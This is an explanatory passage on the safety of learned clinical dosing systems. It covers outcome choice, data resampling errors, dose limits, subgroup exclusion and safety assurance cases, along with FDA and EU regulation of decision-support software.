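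Even an accurate estimate can lead to a bad recommendation if the outcome it predicts leaves out effects that matter to patients. Jia and colleagues describe two large trials, CORTICUS and ADRENAL, in which low-dose hydrocortisone helped patients recover from shock faster but did not reduce deaths. A third trial, which added a second steroid and enrolled patients with more severe shock, found lower mortality. A system trained on recovery from shock could therefore recommend steroids more widely than one trained on survival. Jia and colleagues also want researchers to measure infections, kidney function, muscle and nerve problems, and long-term condition.

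In the 500-patient example, suppose 1% of patients on 4 mg and 6% of patients on 6 mg later develop serious kidney damage, and clinicians would count each case as a loss of 100 points. The true value then falls from 60 to 59 for 4 mg and from 64 to 58 for 6 mg, which makes 4 mg the better dose. A system that leaves kidney damage out of its value calculation would still recommend 6 mg, and the constraint would allow it because 150 patients took that dose.

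### When practice changes after training

Old records may not describe current treatment. If the hospital switches to a tablet from which the body absorbs 50% more of the drug, 6 mg acts like 9 mg used to. In the 500-patient example, the average outcome on 6 mg would fall from 64 to about 54. The support check would miss this change because the records would still show 150 patients on 6 mg.

Retraining on recent records can cause a different problem. Suppose doctors follow the recommendation of 6 mg for 90% of the next 500 patients and treat the other 50 as before. Only 24 would receive 4 mg. If the analyst retrains the system on these records alone and requires at least 30 patients per dose, the system can no longer recommend 4 mg, although nothing suggests that it has become less safe. The hospital would also have little recent evidence for comparing the two doses.

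### Errors made in preparing the records

Most learning methods expect evenly spaced steps, so researchers often group irregular hospital records into fixed intervals (binning) or fill in values at regular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. In 43 of them, researchers had changed the data's timing in one of these ways. Only three studies tested a policy in a prospective human trial.

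Grouping records into time intervals can make a cause look like an effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL at 11:00 and 250 at 12:30, so a nurse increases the insulin at 12:40. Analysts often pair each action with measurements from the previous interval to avoid using information from after the decision. With two-hour intervals, they pair the increase with the reading of 120, and the 250 looks like a result of the extra insulin.

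Frost and colleagues found that binning real intensive-care records reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the paired glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same interval. Averaging also hid dangerous values. For example, readings of 50 and 190 are both outside the target range of 70 to 180, but they average 120.

They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin systems, and modified it so that decisions came at irregular times. A policy trained inside the simulator made the clinician's decisions, which produced the training records. They trained three methods on these records and on resampled versions of them: imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. Finally, they used the learned policies to treat the virtual patients.

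| Training records | Result in the simulator | Estimates from fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original times | Both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Values filled in every 10 minutes | Only implicit Q-learning beat the clinician, by a modest amount | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour intervals | No method beat the clinician | Much too high |
| Four-hour intervals | Every method did worse than the clinician | Much too high |

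Policies trained on resampled records performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. With binned records, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times what the policies actually achieved. An analyst with only the binned records would therefore have had good reason to trial a policy that was worse than usual care.

Both Q-learning methods are designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, but this didn't protect them, because the distorted records made bad actions look familiar and successful. Sepsis researchers commonly use four-hour intervals, so the finding casts doubt on some of the studies described earlier. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals because clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, whereas Frost and colleagues chose the decision times at random. They recommend keeping the original times and using methods that allow for gaps of different lengths.

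Data-entry errors can also create false support. Suppose someone enters the weekly dose instead of the daily dose for 40 of the 150 patients on 6 mg. The records would then contain 40 patients on "42 mg a day", with an average outcome of about 63. That dose would meet a 30-patient minimum and look as good as 6 mg.

### Dose limits and contraindications

A fixed limit of 10 mg would stop the 42 mg recommendation. Such limits come from pharmacology and trials rather than from how often clinicians gave a dose. Contraindication rules likewise forbid a drug for patients with a particular condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a warning not to prescribe certain beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, to a patient with asthma. Another example is an alert for low potassium or magnesium when a clinician prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

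| Situation | Support constraint | Fixed limits and contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians often gave a drug to patients who should not have it | Allows it | Block it |
| A safe dose was rare because of habit | Blocks it | Allow it |
| A usual dose is too high for people with rare genes | Blocks it if the system counts only similar patients | Allow it unless a rule covers those genes |
| Two drugs interact in a way nobody has documented | Blocks the combination if it was rare | Allow it |

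A system can combine dose limits with the support constraint by removing forbidden doses first, then poorly supported ones, and choosing among the rest. Lowering a dose after the system has chosen it is less reliable. Suppose a policy recommends 12 mg of drug A and none of drug B, and the limit for A is 8 mg. Reducing A to 8 mg leaves a combination the policy did not choose. It may be too weak, and the records may contain no patients who received it.

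### Patients the system leaves out

Suppose a hospital gives 60 dialysis patients the same doses in the same proportions as the 500 patients. About 12 receive 2 mg, 29 receive 4 mg, 18 receive 6 mg and one receives 8 mg. No dose reaches the minimum of 30 patients, so the system cannot recommend any dose. The constraint excludes these patients because their group is small, even though clinicians varied their doses just as much.

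A percentage threshold, such as Schweisthal and colleagues' 5% rule, can also exclude a whole group. If a group makes up 4% of patients and clinicians vary its doses widely, every dose in that group could fall below the threshold.

Withholding a recommendation protects patients when the estimates are poor, but it can also deny them a better dose. If the true means in the dialysis group are also 60 and 64, 4 mg would look better than 6 mg in about a quarter of datasets of this size. Always choosing whichever of the two looked better would still give an average outcome of 63, compared with about 59 under usual care. The constraint would leave the dialysis group at about 59 while the larger group improved from 59 to 64, creating a gap of 5 points between groups that doctors had treated equally well.

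Withholding dose recommendations from patient groups with little coverage in the records may be justified if a wrong choice could cause severe harm, or if clinicians know things about these patients that the records omit. It is harder to defend if the hospital never tries to fill the gap. A hospital can check how often each group goes without a recommendation, then collect more records or arrange specialist advice for the groups with little coverage. It needs to check each group separately because small groups hardly affect an average over all patients.

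### Safety assurance for sepsis treatment systems

A safety assurance case sets out the hazards of a system and the evidence that it is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor and colleagues (2022) did this kind of analysis for the AI Clinician. With clinical experts, they defined four hazards that involved giving far too little or far too much fluid or vasopressor for the patient's condition.

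For three of the four hazards, the AI Clinician recommended hazardous treatment less often than doctors gave it in past intensive-care records. The difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a reward that discouraged hazardous choices, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance. The comparison with doctors is uncertain, since doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the records don't include. The test also covers only hazards that experts could describe in advance, so a system could pass and still recommend doses that are slightly wrong for many patients.

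A fuller case for a learned dosing system would need different evidence for each hazard.

| Hazard | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Rarely tried doses | The number of similar patients who received each recommended dose |
| Hidden confounding | Clinicians' reasons for choosing doses, and the Λ at which the recommendation changes |
| Incomplete outcome | Results for survival, side effects and later harm |
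| Changes in practice | Regular comparisons of new patients, products and doses with the training records |
| Data errors | A comparison of processed records with the original charts |
| Groups left out | The share of each group that receives a recommendation |
| Clinicians relying too much on the system | Tests of how clinicians respond to wrong advice |

This evidence could justify a prospective trial but not replace one. Jia and colleagues put learned steroid policies in the least established of their four tiers of evidence. None of these policies has yet proved useful for routine treatment decisions in a prospective study.

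### FDA guidance on decision-support software

US law does not treat all software that advises clinicians as a medical device. The FDA's guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for exemption. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
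3. It supports a clinician's decision without giving a specific instruction.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that tells a doctor to give 6 mg would usually fail the third condition, while a ranked list of suitable doses could meet it. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A support constraint can't establish that only one option is appropriate, because other doses may be suitable even if 6 mg is the only dose with enough records.

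The type of data also matters, because the FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A warfarin tool that uses a reported gene test result is therefore more likely to qualify than one that analyses a raw file of genetic variants.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA warns that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they must act quickly. Its examples of devices include sepsis alarms, software that calculates mealtime insulin doses for patients, and software that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning. Tools that choose vasopressor doses in septic shock would almost certainly be devices too, and might need clearance or approval before sale.

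For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, the training data and the validation results in plain language. Clinicians should be able to see whether the data represent their own patients, including relevant subgroups, and whether any inputs are missing. In one of the guidance's examples, even a tool trained on 100,000 mammography cases counts as a device, partly because clinicians can't tell how the cases were distributed across hospitals and ethnic groups. The FDA does not set a minimum number of patients per dose, but showing how many patients received each dose would help clinicians judge a recommendation.

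The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the legal conditions in other ways.

### EU rules on medical devices and AI

In the European Union, software sold to guide treatment decisions is generally a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts such software in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for dosing warfarin or vasopressors could therefore fall into class III. An independent body has to assess products in all three classes.

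The EU's AI Act also classes AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, as high-risk if they need independent assessment. Their developers must manage risks, use suitably representative data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Neither the EU nor the FDA sets a minimum amount of data for each dose.

Most of these obligations don't yet apply to medical devices. Under the original AI Act, they would have applied from August 2, 2027, but the European Parliament's summary of a July 2026 amendment gives a new date of August 2, 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same new date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

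The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also narrows the definition of "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This would include software that blocks dangerous doses in an infusion pump, but not software that only makes the pump easier to use. The European Commission may limit AI Act requirements where product law already provides equal protection.

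Another change allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It could help a hospital find out whether its dosing system leaves some ethnic groups without recommendations.

The rules may soon change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The aim is to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará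 en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a financial interest in keeping them. The current device rules and the amended AI Act remain in force until the EU adopts a final text.
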